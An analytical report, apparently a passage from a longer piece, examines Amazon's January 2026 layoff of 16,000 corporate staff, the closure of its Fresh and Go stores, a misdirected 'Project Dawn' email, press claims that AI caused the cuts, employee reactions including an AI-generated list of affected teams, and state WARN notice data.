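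If managers made up the same share of the cuts everywhere as in Washington, the layoffs would do little to raise Jassy's ratio of individual contributors to managers. With four contributors for every manager, managers are 20% of the staff, so a layoff in which 22% are managers barely changes the ratio. If Morgan Stanley's estimate of 105,770 managers is right and all of them are corporate staff, managers are about 30% of the corporate workforce, and the same layoff would slightly lower the ratio. Amazon could still have removed layers by cutting a few managers at the right levels, and Washington may not be typical of other locations. But most of the people on the Washington list were not managers, and the wish for fewer layers does not explain why they lost their jobs.

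The large number of software engineers on the list led GeekWire to connect the layoffs with AI coding tools. Amazon had launched one of its own, Kiro, in July. But software engineers make up a large part of Amazon's staff around Seattle, and they could have been the biggest group on the list even if Amazon had cut every profession at the same rate. The filing does not give their share of the workforce before the layoffs, which would be needed to show that Amazon had singled them out.

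## Store closures, a misdirected email and the announcement, January 2026

Amazon announced its second round of corporate job cuts on Wednesday 28 January 2026, but employees had been expecting it since the previous Thursday, when two news agencies reported the plan. The evening before the announcement, some AWS staff received a message of sympathy about layoffs that Amazon had not yet carried out. That week Amazon also said it would close its own-brand grocery stores, which meant job losses separate from the corporate cuts.

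### The reports of 22 January

Bloomberg's *Amazon Gears Up to Ax Thousands More Corporate Employees* (2026) reported on 22 January that Amazon was about to lay off thousands more office staff, possibly starting the following week. Its sources, who had been briefed on the situation, also said that in the first round Amazon had let managers choose between making their cuts in October and waiting until the new year.

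If Bloomberg's account is right, the two rounds were one plan. Managers could only postpone cuts that Amazon had already asked for, so the company must have known in October that many of the January cuts were coming. Software that Amazon introduced between November and January can therefore hardly have been the original reason for those cuts. Jassy's statement in October that the layoffs were not really AI-driven probably applies to much of the January round too, assuming he had the whole plan in mind. Bloomberg's sources are unnamed, but their account fits what Galetti wrote six days later about teams finishing at different times.

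Reuters published a similar story the same day, *Exclusive-Amazon plans thousands more corporate job cuts next week, sources say* (2026), citing two people familiar with the matter. They described the new round as the second half of a plan to cut some 30,000 corporate jobs. They expected about as many cuts as in October, perhaps as early as Tuesday 27 January, in AWS, retail, Prime Video and human resources. An Amazon spokesperson declined to comment. Amazon announced 16,000 cuts on Wednesday 28 January, about 2,000 more than the sources had expected.

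Reuters also noted that the 90 days on the payroll Amazon had given people in October would end on Monday 26 January. Some had presumably used that time to move to another team at Amazon. If Bloomberg's sources were right, they could have joined a team whose manager had put off cuts until January.

### The end of Amazon Fresh and Amazon Go

On Tuesday 27 January, Amazon said it would close all its Amazon Fresh and Amazon Go stores. GeekWire counted 57 Fresh and 15 Go stores, while Wahba (2026), in *Amazon is closing its futuristic Go and Fresh stores*, gave 58 and 14. Both counts total 72, so they probably differ only in how they classify one store. Most of the stores closed on Sunday 1 February, but those in California stayed open for another 45 days because of the state's notice rules.

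Amazon Go was a chain of small convenience stores without cashiers. The first opened to Amazon's Seattle employees in 2016 and to the public in 2018, according to Newsday. Amazon Fresh was a chain of mass-market grocery stores, and the first opened in Woodland Hills, California, in 2020. Amazon had 44 Fresh stores and 30 Go stores in 2023. By January 2026, it had already halved the number of Go stores and added more Fresh stores.

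The Go stores used Just Walk Out, a system that charges shoppers for what they take without requiring them to check out. According to Amazon, a shopper enters with a credit card or by scanning a palm, and the system assigns that person a temporary numeric code tied to the payment method. Ceiling cameras track the position of each shopper and their hands. When a shopper takes a product off a shelf, software identifies it and adds it to a virtual cart, then removes it if the shopper puts it back. Cameras have trouble seeing items as small as a packet of chewing gum, so weight sensors in the shelves detect when one is removed, and the software combines both signals. When the shopper leaves, the system charges the card and deletes the code.

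Unusual behaviour is the difficult part. Gérard Medioni, the scientist who led the work, compared the system to self-driving cars, which handle ordinary situations well but must also deal with "a long tail of complex cases". His team could not film enough of these cases, so it trained the system on video clips of artificial shoppers made with generative AI. A later version analyses video, shelf weights, product images and a 3D map of the store in a single model, according to RFID Roundup's *Amazon Using AI, RFID for Retail Checkout* (2024). Each shop also needs its own set-up. Amazon describes engineers mapping a store's layout with lasers to work out the fewest cameras they can use, which keeps costs down.

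Most of the 72 stores were no longer using this technology, so the closures are not clear evidence that it failed. RFID Roundup, a trade blog, mentioned in September 2024 that Amazon had recently removed Just Walk Out from its Fresh stores. Meanwhile, the technology spread to more sites run by other companies. Amazon counted more than 85 such locations in 2023 and more than 360, in five countries, when it announced the closures. Many are in places such as stadiums and hospitals, where people are in a hurry and buy only a few things.

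Amazon said it was closing the stores because, despite "encouraging signals", it had not found a "truly distinctive customer experience with the right economic model" for large-scale expansion. It published no profit or loss figures for the stores. Outside analysts mostly agreed, in blunter terms. Neil Saunders of the research firm GlobalData said in Axios' *Amazon closing Fresh and Go stores as it expands Whole Foods* (2026) that neither chain "delivered clear differentiation for shoppers". According to Asian Trader's *Amazon closing Fresh and Go stores in Whole Foods push*, Zak Stambor of eMarketer thought the stores had shown what was technologically possible "but not what was viable economically". Wahba complained of "how blah the merchandise was".

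There had been a hint of the closures in October, on the same call at which Jassy attributed the layoffs to culture. GeekWire recalled that Mark Mahaney of Evercore ISI also asked him then whether Amazon still needed the Fresh stores. Jassy replied that the company continued "to experiment with various formats", then spoke much more enthusiastically about same-day delivery of fresh food.

Amazon is investing in that service and in Whole Foods, the organic grocery chain it bought in 2017. It plans to add more than 100 Whole Foods stores over the next few years to the 550 or so it has, and to convert some of the Fresh stores. It also planned to increase the number of small Whole Foods Daily Shops from five to ten by the end of 2026. Amazon reported that sales of perishable food through same-day delivery had grown 40-fold since January 2025, but it did not give the starting figure, which may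 have been tiny. It also won approval for its own 230,000-square-foot "supercenter" near Chicago, which will sell groceries and general merchandise and is expected to open in 2027.

Amazon did not say how many people worked in the 72 stores, but some state filings give numbers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) listed 983 job losses at six Fresh stores around Philadelphia, and Amazon (2026) reported about 691 at five stores in northern Virginia in a notice to state officials. The average across these 11 stores is 152. If the other Fresh stores were of similar size, all 57 employed about 8,700 people, and the Go stores would add a few more.

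These people were not corporate employees. In Virginia, 508 of the 691 were "retail store associates", 159 prepared food and the remaining 24 were managers, nearly all of them store managers. They lost their jobs because the shops closed, not because cameras took over their work.

The store jobs were not part of the 16,000 either. GeekWire wrote that the two sets of cuts "appear to be separate", and Amazon's filings in Washington State support this. The company filed one notice there for 2,198 layoffs and another for 401 from the closures, according to Dailyfly's *Amazon Files Notice for over 2,000 Job Cuts in Washington State* (2026). If the 16,000 had included the 8,700 store workers, only about 7,300 of the cuts would have been to office staff.

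Wahba, however, wrote that the 16,000 corporate layoffs included "some related to the Go and Fresh closures". He most likely meant office staff who planned, supplied or supported the stores. Amazon was reorganising that part of the business anyway, and on the day of the closures it moved online grocery logistics into its worldwide operations division. Job cuts caused by store closures have little to do with layers of management or AI. Neither Wahba nor Amazon said how many of the 16,000 cuts were related to the closures.

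### The email about Project Dawn

Late that Tuesday, some AWS employees received a calendar invitation for 5 a.m. Pacific time the next day, with the subject line "Send Project Dawn email". Colleen Aubrey, a senior vice president at AWS, wrote the text, but an assistant appears to have sent it, according to Briefly's *Some Amazon employees get 'Project Dawn' calendar invitation discussing upcoming job cuts*, which summarises a Business Insider report. FashionUnited's *Amazon unintentionally announces layoffs in mistaken email sent to employees* also described an invitation from an executive assistant that contained a draft email.

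Reports by Reuters and Bloomberg, which both saw the message, described an email and a meeting invitation. The subject line, "Send Project Dawn email", sounds like a reminder. Somebody may have created a 5 a.m. calendar entry as a reminder to send Aubrey's message, pasted in the draft and added its intended recipients, causing the calendar software to send them the entry with the draft in it. This would explain both descriptions, but it is a guess, as Amazon did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

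Aubrey wrote in her draft that "impacted colleagues" in the United States, Canada and Costa Rica had been notified, but Amazon had not yet told any of them. She also referred to a message from Galetti that employees could not find because Galetti had not sent it, as Bloomberg's *Amazon Sends Premature Layoff Email to Workers Fearing Big Cuts* (2026) pointed out. Both statements would presumably have been true when the email was due, at 5 a.m. on Wednesday. Galetti's memo did come out before then, since Bloomberg was already quoting it at 4:20 a.m. Seattle time.

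The press had already reported the cuts when Amazon sent the draft email early. But an AWS employee who read in it on Tuesday evening that Amazon had notified everyone affected, and who had heard nothing, could reasonably have concluded that their job was safe.

The sender cancelled the invitation almost immediately, according to Slack messages seen by Reuters, whose story Allwork.Space republished as *Amazon Flubs Wednesday Layoff With Errant Internal Email To AWS Staff* (2026). By then, employees had shared the invitation with journalists. It confirmed that cuts were coming to AWS on Wednesday and named three of the affected countries, but Reuters still could not say how many people would lose their jobs.

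The exact meaning of "Project Dawn" is unclear. Reuters understood it as Amazon's name for the layoffs. GeekWire, citing Business Insider, called it "an internal efficiency initiative", which could include more than layoffs. The invitation went to AWS staff, and the published extracts do not show whether other divisions also used the name.

Aubrey was in charge of applied AI solutions at AWS, so she was at least as likely as any other executive to attribute the cuts to AI. The passages that journalists quoted do not mention it. "Changes like this are hard on everyone," she wrote, and the decisions would help "position our organization and AWS for future success". She said the cuts continued "more than a year" of work on "reducing layers, increasing ownership, and removing bureaucracy". That work would have begun before Jassy's forecast about AI, and she was most likely thinking of his memo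 of September 2024.

The next morning, Galetti used the same words about layers, ownership and bureaucracy in the same order, so Amazon had evidently agreed on the wording in advance. Aubrey's draft therefore does not independently support the official explanation, but it shows that at least one division was preparing to give its staff the same reason that Amazon gave the public.

### Galetti's memo of 28 January

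Galetti began her short message, which Amazon published on its website, by telling employees that the company was making "additional organizational changes" that would affect some of their colleagues. She said she recognised this was difficult news.

She attributed the cuts to the effort she had described in October to reduce layers, increase ownership and remove bureaucracy. Many teams had finalised their changes that month, she wrote, but others "did not complete that work until now". Bloomberg's sources had given a similar account, except that they described managers as free to wait rather than teams as needing longer. She presented the new cuts as the rest of the October ones and gave no new reason for them.

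She then said the reductions would affect "approximately 16,000 roles across Amazon". She had specified corporate roles in October but did not do so this time, so the figure could have included store workers. Amazon's separate filings for the stores are useful evidence on this point. She did not name the teams affected or say how many managers would go.

After briefly covering the 90-day job search and severance, she wrote that Amazon would keep hiring and would invest in "strategic areas and functions" that mattered most to its future. She did not name these areas. AI was very probably one of them, given how much Amazon was spending on it, but the phrase could cover almost anything the company wanted to keep. She then wrote that Amazon was "still in the early stages of building every one of our businesses", which did not identify the areas either.

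Galetti anticipated that employees would ask whether this was "the beginning of a new rhythm", with broad reductions every few months. "That's not our plan," she answered. This was weaker than a promise, since a company can change its plans, and it ruled out only a regular series of broad cuts. Another large round later would not contradict it, nor would any number of small ones. In the next sentence she allowed for smaller cuts, writing that every team would keep evaluating its ownership, speed and capacity to invent, and "make adjustments as appropriate".

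In October she had anticipated a different question, why Amazon was cutting jobs when it was doing well, and had answered that the world was changing quickly and AI was letting companies innovate faster than ever. The question was just as pressing in January, when The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Amazon cuts about 16,000 corporate jobs in the latest round of layoffs* (2026) noted that Amazon's most recent quarterly profit was up nearly 40%, to about $21 billion. This time she left out both the question and the answer, which had contained her only mention of AI.

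Galetti's announcement partly echoed her October memo. She wrote that evaluating teams in this way had never been more important, "in a world that's changing faster than ever". Readers who remembered the October memo could easily have taken this as a reference to AI, and she may well have meant them to. But even the October memo had not attributed any of the cuts to work that AI had taken over.

Galetti may have left AI out of the January memo because it was not the reason for the cuts. But Amazon had a good reason to avoid the word either way, because the October sentence had produced headlines blaming AI for the layoffs, which a spokesperson and then Jassy had to play down. The omission is therefore weak evidence that AI played no part, though it does mean that nobody can cite the memo as Amazon's admission that AI caused the cuts.

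### Where the news reports got AI from

Many reports on the January cuts still mentioned AI. Some took the reference from the October memo. Dunn, Shalvey and Zahn (2026), in *Amazon to reduce workforce by 16,000, company says in email to staff*, wrote that Amazon had attributed the first round of cuts partly to a business landscape that AI was changing. They quoted Galetti and made clear that her words were from October.

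Reuters was less careful, and its wording shifted over six days. On 22 January it reported that Amazon had "tied" the October cuts to "the rise of artificial intelligence software", and quoted Jassy's denial. On 27 January, its story about the misdirected email said Amazon had tied them to "the increased use of artificial intelligence" and left out the denial. On 28 January, a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *Amazon Cuts 16,000 Jobs Globally, Second Round of Layoffs in 3 Months*, said Amazon was cutting jobs while it "expands the adoption of artificial intelligence tools". Reuters had turned Galetti's October point about faster innovation at companies in general into one about Amazon's own use of AI, although Amazon had made no new statement about AI and the cuts.

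Others relied on Jassy's forecast of June 2025. Hallam (2026), in *Amazon cuts more corporate jobs in post-pandemic downsize*, fairly reported it as something Jassy had said the previous summer. The Philadelphia Inquirer wrote near the top of its article that Amazon "has said it plans to use generative artificial intelligence to replace corporate workers". This goes further than Jassy's forecast, which was not a plan to replace anyone in particular. The same article later quoted his October explanation, "It's culture", but gave readers little help in choosing between the chief executive's two accounts.

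Fox Business' *Amazon to cut 16,000 roles as it looks to invest in AI* (2026) reported that Amazon would continue "to invest heavily in areas such as artificial intelligence". That was true, but Galetti did not say it in her message. She promised to invest in "strategic areas", and Fox Business seems to have added AI as an example.

In *Amazon lays off 16,000 employees in major reduction of force*, Nickelsburg (2026) reported Amazon's explanation that it was reducing bureaucracy after overhiring in the pandemic. She also reported that experts believed the layoffs were meant to free up money for data centres. On that view, AI could have led to the layoffs even if it couldn't do the employees' work.

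Several reporters, including Nickelsburg and Hallam, also gave overhiring as one of Amazon's own reasons, though Galetti had not mentioned that in January either. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Cut 16,000 Corporate Positions to Trim Bureaucracy* (2026) stayed closer to her text but described Amazon as the latest company "to target managers", although she did not use the word "managers". That is a natural inference from "reducing layers", but there is reason to be wary of it, because only about 22% of the affected staff in the October Washington filing had manager-level titles.

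Reporters have to provide background, and Jassy's forecast was relevant to a large layoff seven months later. But most of the outlets that connected the January cuts with AI were drawing on the same email from June and the same few sentences from October, so readers could mistake half a dozen articles for as many separate pieces of evidence.

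## How employees reacted and tried to learn who would be cut

Amazon staff had begun to organise against the company's AI plans before the January cuts, and more than 1,000 people signed an open letter in late 2025. In January, employees mostly joked and swapped news on Slack. One used an internal AI tool to compile a list of the affected teams, which Amazon had not published.

### The open letter of November 2025

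On 26 November 2025, four weeks after Amazon announced the first 14,000 cuts, the staff group Amazon Employees for Climate Justice published a letter to Jassy and his senior leadership team. The signatories objected to a "warp-speed approach to AI development", which they expected to do "staggering damage to democracy, to our jobs, and to the earth".

*'Warp-Speed AI Approach Will Do Staggering Damage To Jobs & Earth'* (Kanchwala, 2025) reported that 1,039 Amazon employees had signed the letter by 1 December 2025. By November 2026, 1,235 employees and 4,034 people outside the company had signed. The 16,000 cuts in January were therefore not followed by a large increase in employee signatures, though employees who had just watched colleagues lose their jobs may have been more afraid to sign.

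The group published job titles but no names. Many signatories were software engineers, including some who worked on AI, but others were recruiters, warehouse workers, Whole Foods cashiers and drivers for delivery contractors. Even if all 1,235 had been office staff, they would have made up only about 0.35% of the corporate workforce, though that share is weak evidence of how many others agreed with them.

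On jobs, the signatories wrote that Amazon was forcing them to use AI while investing in "a future where it's easier to discard us". They cited Jassy's forecast of a smaller workforce but did not mention the 14,000 cuts or claim that AI could already do their work. They complained that managers now expected more output in less time, ordered them to build AI tools for "wasteful use cases" and invested little in their careers. An AWS engineer told WIRED that some colleagues were under pressure to double their productivity with AI or risk losing their jobs, according to LeadDev's *Amazon employees demand a voice in AI decisions amid layoff fears* (2025).

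These complaints match what Amazon engineers told The New York Times in May 2025. They are only weak evidence that AI had made any employees unnecessary, because if managers were setting targets that the tools could not yet support, the remaining staff may simply have been working harder.

The signatories made three demands. Two concerned clean energy for data centres and an end to AI for "violence, surveillance, or mass deportation". The third was for working groups of non-managers across the company, with "significant ownership" over three matters:

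- the goals of their part of Amazon, and whether and how it should use AI
- whether and how Amazon carries out layoffs or hiring freezes related to AI
- how to limit the side effects of AI, such as environmental damage

If "ownership" had its usual meaning at Amazon, the groups could have blocked a layoff. But the signatories asked only for "significant" ownership, which could also mean a right to be consulted. Jeff Watkins, chief technology officer of the firm CreateFuture, told LeadDev that tech workers in general were moving from vague worries to requests for formal structures, including vetoes over some uses of AI. He also thought people wanted an explicit commitment that AI would not be used to cut jobs. The Amazon signatories wanted a say in such cuts rather than a ban on them.

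The demand was weak in practice because someone would have to decide which layoffs were "AI-related". Amazon had said in October that AI was not the reason for the vast majority of its cuts. If the company had classified the layoffs itself, the working groups would have had almost nothing to discuss in January.

Amazon spokesperson Brad Glasser called the claim that the company had abandoned its climate commitments "categorically false", according to Paoli (2025), in *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter*. On AI-related job cuts, he referred the reporter to Galetti's October memo, which was an odd choice because Galetti had not addressed whether Amazon's own staff were losing work to software. Kelly Nantel's denial of the same day would have been a more direct answer. Glasser's published remarks did not address the working groups.

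### Waiting for the January cuts

Business Insider also reported on 22 January that the cuts were coming. Briefly's *Amazon staff cope with looming layoffs by roasting Jeff Bezos' '2-pizza rule'*, which summarises Business Insider's story, says employees posted jokes in a Slack channel with more than 26,000 members in the days before Amazon confirmed the cuts. That membership is equivalent to about 7% of the corporate workforce and is over 20 times the number who signed the letter, though joining a channel takes much less courage than signing the letter did.

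Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, had a rule that two pizzas should be enough to feed everyone in a meeting, and people at Amazon also speak of "two-pizza teams". One employee posted a picture of a very thin slice with the caption "how we feed two pizza teams". Another posted a picture of two pizza boxes with the AWS logo, captioned "did someone say 2 pizza team?" The logo referred to Amazon's cloud business, where staff expected many of the cuts to fall.

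One employee remarked that increasing managers' "span of control" seemed to be the new trend, according to UNN's *Amazon's internal chat exploded with memes in anticipation of new layoffs*. A manager's span of control is the number of people who report directly to them, and widening it is the standard way to remove layers of management. For example, an organisation with 4,096 people who manage nobody needs 585 managers in four layers, including a single boss at the top, if each manager has eight direct reports, but only 273 managers in three layers if each has 16.

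Removing layers of management, as Amazon said it was doing, makes each manager's team larger, whereas the employees' pizza jokes were about teams getting smaller. Both can happen in one company if some teams lose people and others merge.

The misdirected email of 27 January wrongly told AWS staff that Amazon had already notified everyone affected. Bloomberg described it as one more worry for people who had been anticipating layoffs for days. The announcement the next morning contained only the total number of job cuts, so employees who had received no notice still could not tell which of the teams they worked with had lost people.

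### The Pippin list

On the day of the announcement, an employee tried to fill this gap by using Pippin, an internal AI tool, on Slack messages. Amazon staff use Pippin to draft, summarise and review documents. People Matters, a human resources publication, cites an internal Amazon document that describes the tool as turning ideas into technical designs.

The Hans India's *Amid Amazon's 16,000 Layoffs, Employee Uses AI Tool* reports that the employee shared the result with the message "Used Pippin to help me parse conversations from today." The message came with a warning that the information "may not be 100 per cent accurate" and ended "Take care, everyone!"

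The resulting list of teams that the layoffs might have affected included several parts of AWS, such as database and networking teams, as well as Alexa, retail and human resources. Business Insider published a version that it had edited for length and clarity. It cautioned that the list was AI-generated, appeared to be based on Slack conversations and might contain errors, according to Briefly's *An Amazon employee used an AI tool to analyze potential teams*. Amazon did not respond to a request to verify it.

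Business Insider also looked separately at internal messages about layoffs in five teams:

| Team | What it does |
|---|---|
| Bedrock | AWS's AI service |
| Redshift | AWS's data warehouse, for storing and analysing large amounts of data |
| ProServe | Consulting for AWS customers |
| Prime | Amazon's subscription service |
| Delivery Experience | The last stage of delivery, to the customer's door |

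This makes the list more credible for those five teams, but the journalists also relied on messages among employees, possibly including some that Pippin had processed. The list is the only evidence for the other teams. It doesn't show how many people each team lost, so a team that lost one person looks the same as one that Amazon closed.

Amazon had announced the cuts that morning, and the employee asked Pippin to go through what colleagues had posted that day. The Hans India's headline described the tool as predicting "Who Might Be Next", and its article described an attempt to forecast where cuts might land. This is wrong, or at least goes well beyond the employee's own description. A forecast would have required information about decisions still to come, such as budgets or managers' plans, whereas Pippin summarised what people were already saying. If some of them were guessing about further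 cuts, as they may have been, the summary would have repeated their guesses.

A list made this way tends to overstate the cuts in teams whose members post a lot. If Amazon cuts *n* people from a team and each has an independent chance *p* of posting about it where the tool can find the message, the chance of at least one post is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With some invented values for *p*, the chance that a team shows up is:

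| People cut from the team | Quiet team (0.2% post) | Average team (2% post) | Talkative team (10% post) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 10% | 41% |
| 50 | 10% | 64% | 99% |
| 200 | 33% | 98% | Almost 100% |

A talkative team that loses five people is more likely to appear on the list than a quiet one that loses 200. Software engineers probably discuss work on Slack more than, say, lawyers or buyers do, so the many AWS teams on the list are poor evidence that most of the cuts were in AWS. Employees whose team was missing from the list also could not safely assume that it had no cuts.

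Rumours are another problem. If one person writes that a team has been cut and ten others repeat it, a summary can make this look like eleven separate reports. Software searching for team names near the word "layoffs" may count a question such as "Has anyone heard about Redshift?" as news. Anyone who repeated the exercise after the list was posted on Slack would also have picked up that list as a source. Nobody outside Amazon can tell how many of these errors occurred, because neither the original messages nor the employee's instructions to Pippin are public.

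The list gives no reasons for the cuts, so it does little to show whether AI caused them. It does include Bedrock, Amazon's own AI service, and messages that Business Insider checked separately also concerned layoffs there, even though AI was almost certainly one of the company's "biggest bets". Amazon was evidently not just moving jobs from older businesses into AI. It may have been removing managers at Bedrock or replacing one kind of specialist with another, but it is impossible to say which without numbers.

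### Pinterest's dismissals and Amazon's investigation

In a similar episode that same week, the image-sharing company Pinterest fired two engineers who had built a tool to track its layoffs, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Pinterest cracks down on dissent, fires engineers for an internal layoff tool*. Pinterest had announced that it would lay off less than 15% of its staff and move resources to AI. The two built the tool after the chief security officer told engineers that the company would not circulate a list of those affected, to protect their privacy.

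Pinterest said the two engineers had written scripts "improperly accessing confidential company information" to find the names and locations of everyone dismissed, and had then shared the results. If that account is accurate, they did something quite different from the Amazon employee, who summarised colleagues' conversations and shared a list of teams. Pinterest's management had also just told the engineers that it would not release the information. The reports on Pippin do not mention any punishment.

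Amazon responded more harshly a few months later to employees who criticised it outside the company. On 3 June 2026, the software engineers Patrick Schloesser, Liesl Wigand and Darius Irani spoke in favour of tighter rules for data centres at a Seattle City Council hearing. According to Rogelberg's *'Big Tech is desperate'* (2026), Schloesser contrasted Amazon's spending on AI with the 30,000 corporate layoffs. An Amazon spokesperson replied, "We respect our colleagues' right to voice their opinions."

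Two weeks later, Amazon was investigating all three, Moon (2026) reported in *Amazon is investigating three employees who spoke out*. The engineers accused the company of threatening their jobs over the testimony. The group behind the 2025 letter continued its campaign regardless. In November 2026, a dozen current and former employees described the campaign to the Financial Times, according to Faisal (2026) in *More Than 1,000 Amazon Workers Are Campaigning*.

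## Who lost their jobs and on what terms

Amazon did not publish a breakdown of the 16,000 job cuts by place, profession or rank. When the news service The Center Square asked how many were in the Seattle area, a spokesperson replied, "We aren't breaking down by city," according to Dailyfly's *Nearly 2,200 Seattle-area jobs included in latest round of Amazon corporate layoffs*. But Amazon had to report many of the cuts to US state governments. These reports, called WARN notices, cover about a fifth of the January total and give some idea of which jobs those people held.

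### The Washington State notice

Washington's notice is the most useful because the state requires employers to submit the job titles of everyone affected, according to the Washington Employment Security Department's *When Washington's version of the WARN Act applies*. Employers must also submit names, which the department removes before publishing the notice.

Amazon's notice of 30 January covered 2,198 corporate employees. More than 1,400 worked in Seattle, about 630 in nearby Bellevue, and the rest elsewhere in Washington or remotely, according to Halverson's *Amazon lays off almost 2,200 Seattle-area employees*. The October cuts affected 2,303 people in the state, about 1,800 of them in Seattle, including 361 in a single tower, Axios reported. Seattle's share of the state's cuts therefore fell from 78% to about 64%, while Bellevue's rose.

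GeekWire found that more than half of the people in the January notice worked in Amazon's core product and engineering organisations. Software developers were the largest group, and many engineering managers, programme managers and technical product managers also lost their jobs. The others worked in areas such as sales, marketing, design, business intelligence, software testing and human resources.

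Software engineers were also the largest group cut in October, but that round also hit the video games division and many recruiters and human resources staff. It included legal, tax and advertising sales staff too, who are largely absent from the January list. Most of the cuts to lawyers and recruiters came in October, and the January round fell more heavily on the people who build Amazon's technology. This fits Galetti's explanation that some teams took longer to finish their changes, and Bloomberg's report that managers could choose when to make their cuts.

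Washington accounted for 13.7% of the January cuts and 16.5% of the October ones. The Seattle region has about 14% of Amazon's corporate workforce (some 50,000 of 350,000 people), so neither round fell much more heavily there than elsewhere. Across both rounds, the Washington notices covered 4,501 people, or about 9% of the region's office staff, while Amazon cut roughly 8.6% of its corporate workforce worldwide. Both workforce figures are approximate, so the difference is too small to mean much.

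Mark Harmsworth of the Washington Policy Center, a think tank, told The Center Square that AI and "normal downsizing" had caused the region's tech layoffs and that companies were also looking to move staff to other states. But Washington did not lose clearly more than its share of the jobs Amazon cut, as it probably would have if the company had been moving many jobs out of the state.

### Managers, engineers and AI specialists

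GeekWire reported a "significant number" of "Manager III" and "Senior Manager" titles in software and product teams, and took this as a sign that Amazon was removing layers of oversight. CRN's *Amazon Layoffs Hit Software Developers, Engineers, Directors And Managers In Washington* also lists directors of finance, software development, research science and design among the jobs in the notice. Directors usually manage other managers, so cutting their jobs can remove a layer. These titles are the notice's best evidence for Amazon's official explanation.

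It is still unclear how many managers lost their jobs in January, because GeekWire did not publish a count. CRN's *AWS Layoffs Hit US And Canada Employees As Amazon Sheds 16,000 Jobs* reports "hundreds" in Washington, but most of its examples are programme, product, risk and customer success managers, who often manage a product or a client relationship rather than staff. The October count of more than 500 manager-level titles may also include some such managers. If so, fewer than 22% of the people cut in Washington that month had run a team.

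The January layoff raised Jassy's ratio of individual contributors to managers in Washington only if managers were a larger share of the 2,198 people laid off than of Amazon's office staff there. That would take more than about 440 managers if they are 20% of the office staff, or about 660 if they are 30%. GeekWire's "significant number" could be above or below either figure.

The software developers on the list were software development engineers I, II and III, grades that run from entry level to senior. If AI coding tools had been the main reason for the cuts, beginners might have lost the most jobs, because their simpler tasks are easier to automate. CRN reported hundreds of cuts across the three grades but did not give a figure for each, so this is only a weak argument against AI as the cause. The large number of developers on the list is no better evidence for AI as the cause than it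 was in October.

Amazon also cut people who may well have been working on AI. CRN's list of the larger groups affected in January includes applied scientists and research scientists, and applied scientists at Amazon often develop machine learning systems. CRN's *Amazon Layoffs Hit Managers, Software Engineers, Scientists And Recruiters* quotes a dismissed employee who wrote on LinkedIn in October that the layoffs had "deeply affected" her organisation, Visual Search. Her team had worked on Amazon Lens, which lets shoppers search for a product with a photo. Jassy had mentioned this kind of search in his June 2025 email as an example of Amazon's progress in AI.

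### Notices in other states

In California, Amazon reported 1,025 layoffs at 27 offices in January, after 1,540 in October, according to notices published by California EDD, the state's employment department. According to Briefly's *Huge Amazon layoff hits 27 California offices*, citing the news site SFGATE, software engineers were again hit particularly hard in January, and the notices also covered designers, marketers, data scientists and managers. Amazon did not announce that it would close any of the offices.

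Southern California accounted for almost all of the drop in the state's job cuts between the two rounds. Amazon cut 760 jobs at its offices in and around Los Angeles, Irvine and San Diego in October, and 256 in January. In the San Francisco Bay Area, it cut 780 and then 769. As in Washington, the second round was concentrated more on technology. The October cuts to video games may explain part of Southern California's drop, since Amazon has a game studio in Irvine.

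The October figures for New York and New Jersey come from WARNTracker, a website that compiles WARN notices. It lists 660 people in New York City and 72 in Jersey City. It lists another 287 in New York under 28 January 2026, but the site generally gives the date jobs end, so these people were probably part of the October round too. For the January round, the Miami Herald's *Amazon layoffs hit four states this week* mentions 135 people at a corporate office in New York City.

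| Corporate employees in WARN notices | October round | January round |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | 2,303 | 2,198 |
| California | 1,540 | 1,025 |
| New York City and Jersey City | At least 732 | At least 135 |
| Total | At least 4,575 | At least 3,358 |
| Share of the announced cuts | About 33% | About 21% |

Most of the other 79% of the January cuts must have been abroad or at US offices with too few layoffs to require a notice. Under federal law, Amazon could lay off 499 people in a month at an office of 5,000 without giving notice, so some of these cuts may have been in the US.

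Some larger published totals are misleading. WARNTracker gives a total of 6,834 for the October round, but it most likely counted one notice twice, since its Washington figure of 4,606 is exactly double the 2,303 that Amazon reported there. The Newsweek story in the Miami Herald gives 4,865 layoffs in California for late April, but nearly four-fifths of these were grocery workers whose stores were closing.

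The Washington figures also exclude 84 people whose jobs Amazon cut separately, with the first departures due on 2 February. Amazon described these terminations as "individual business decisions" unconnected to any wider cuts. According to GeekWire, the company had to report them because Washington's new law requires an employer that has filed a notice to disclose any other terminations within 90 days.

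### Employees outside the United States

AWS executives Prasad Kalyanaraman and Colleen Aubrey told their staff that AWS had finished notifying affected employees in the United States and Canada. In other regions, they wrote, the company was following local rules, which might include "time for consultation with employee representatives" and could delay notifications. Bloomberg reported that Aubrey's misdirected draft had also named Costa Rica, but the sentence CRN quoted from the final memo did not.

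AWS also told CRN that it notified the vast majority of its affected employees on 28 January. If notification was still pending in most other countries, the AWS cuts must have fallen mainly on North America. However, AWS may not have counted people in countries where it had to consult before making a final decision. It declined to say how many of its employees were affected or which parts of the business they worked in.

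In Britain, for example, an employer that plans to make 100 or more people redundant at one site within 90 days must begin consulting at least 45 days before the first dismissal. If Amazon began on 28 January, the first dismissals could not have taken effect before mid-March. Staff there might have known in January that their team was at risk but not whether they would lose their own jobs. The figure of 16,000 presumably includes estimates for countries that require consultation, which may be one reason Galetti called it approximate. Amazon gave no figure for Britain or any country in continental Europe.

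Kanchwala (2026) wrote in *Amazon Confirms 16,000 Job Cuts Starting Today* that thousands of people in India were expected to lose their jobs and that Chennai was reportedly hit hard. She wrote on the day of the announcement and named no source for either claim, so the number is best treated as a rumour. The Union of IT and ITES Employees, which represents Indian IT workers, condemned the layoffs as illegal. Kanchwala also noted that Amazon had not set out terms for staff outside the United States. Galetti had written only that the time staff had to find another job at Amazon would vary with local requirements.

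### Notice, internal transfers and severance

When Amazon cut the 84 jobs in Washington, spokesperson Brad Glasser said the terms were 90 days of "full pay and benefits, transitional health coverage, and job placement services". Amazon probably offered similar terms in the large rounds.

In a letter to Virginia officials about its store closures, Amazon (2026) promised to pay affected employees until their separation date, provided that they did not resign first. The letter concerned shop workers, but its sentence on internal transfers is identical to one in the Washington notice for office staff, so the rest is probably standard wording too. Under these terms, an employee who finds an outside job after 30 days and immediately resigns to start it gives up about two months' pay. Amazon also ruled out "bumping rights", which would let an employee with long service take a more junior colleague's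 job.

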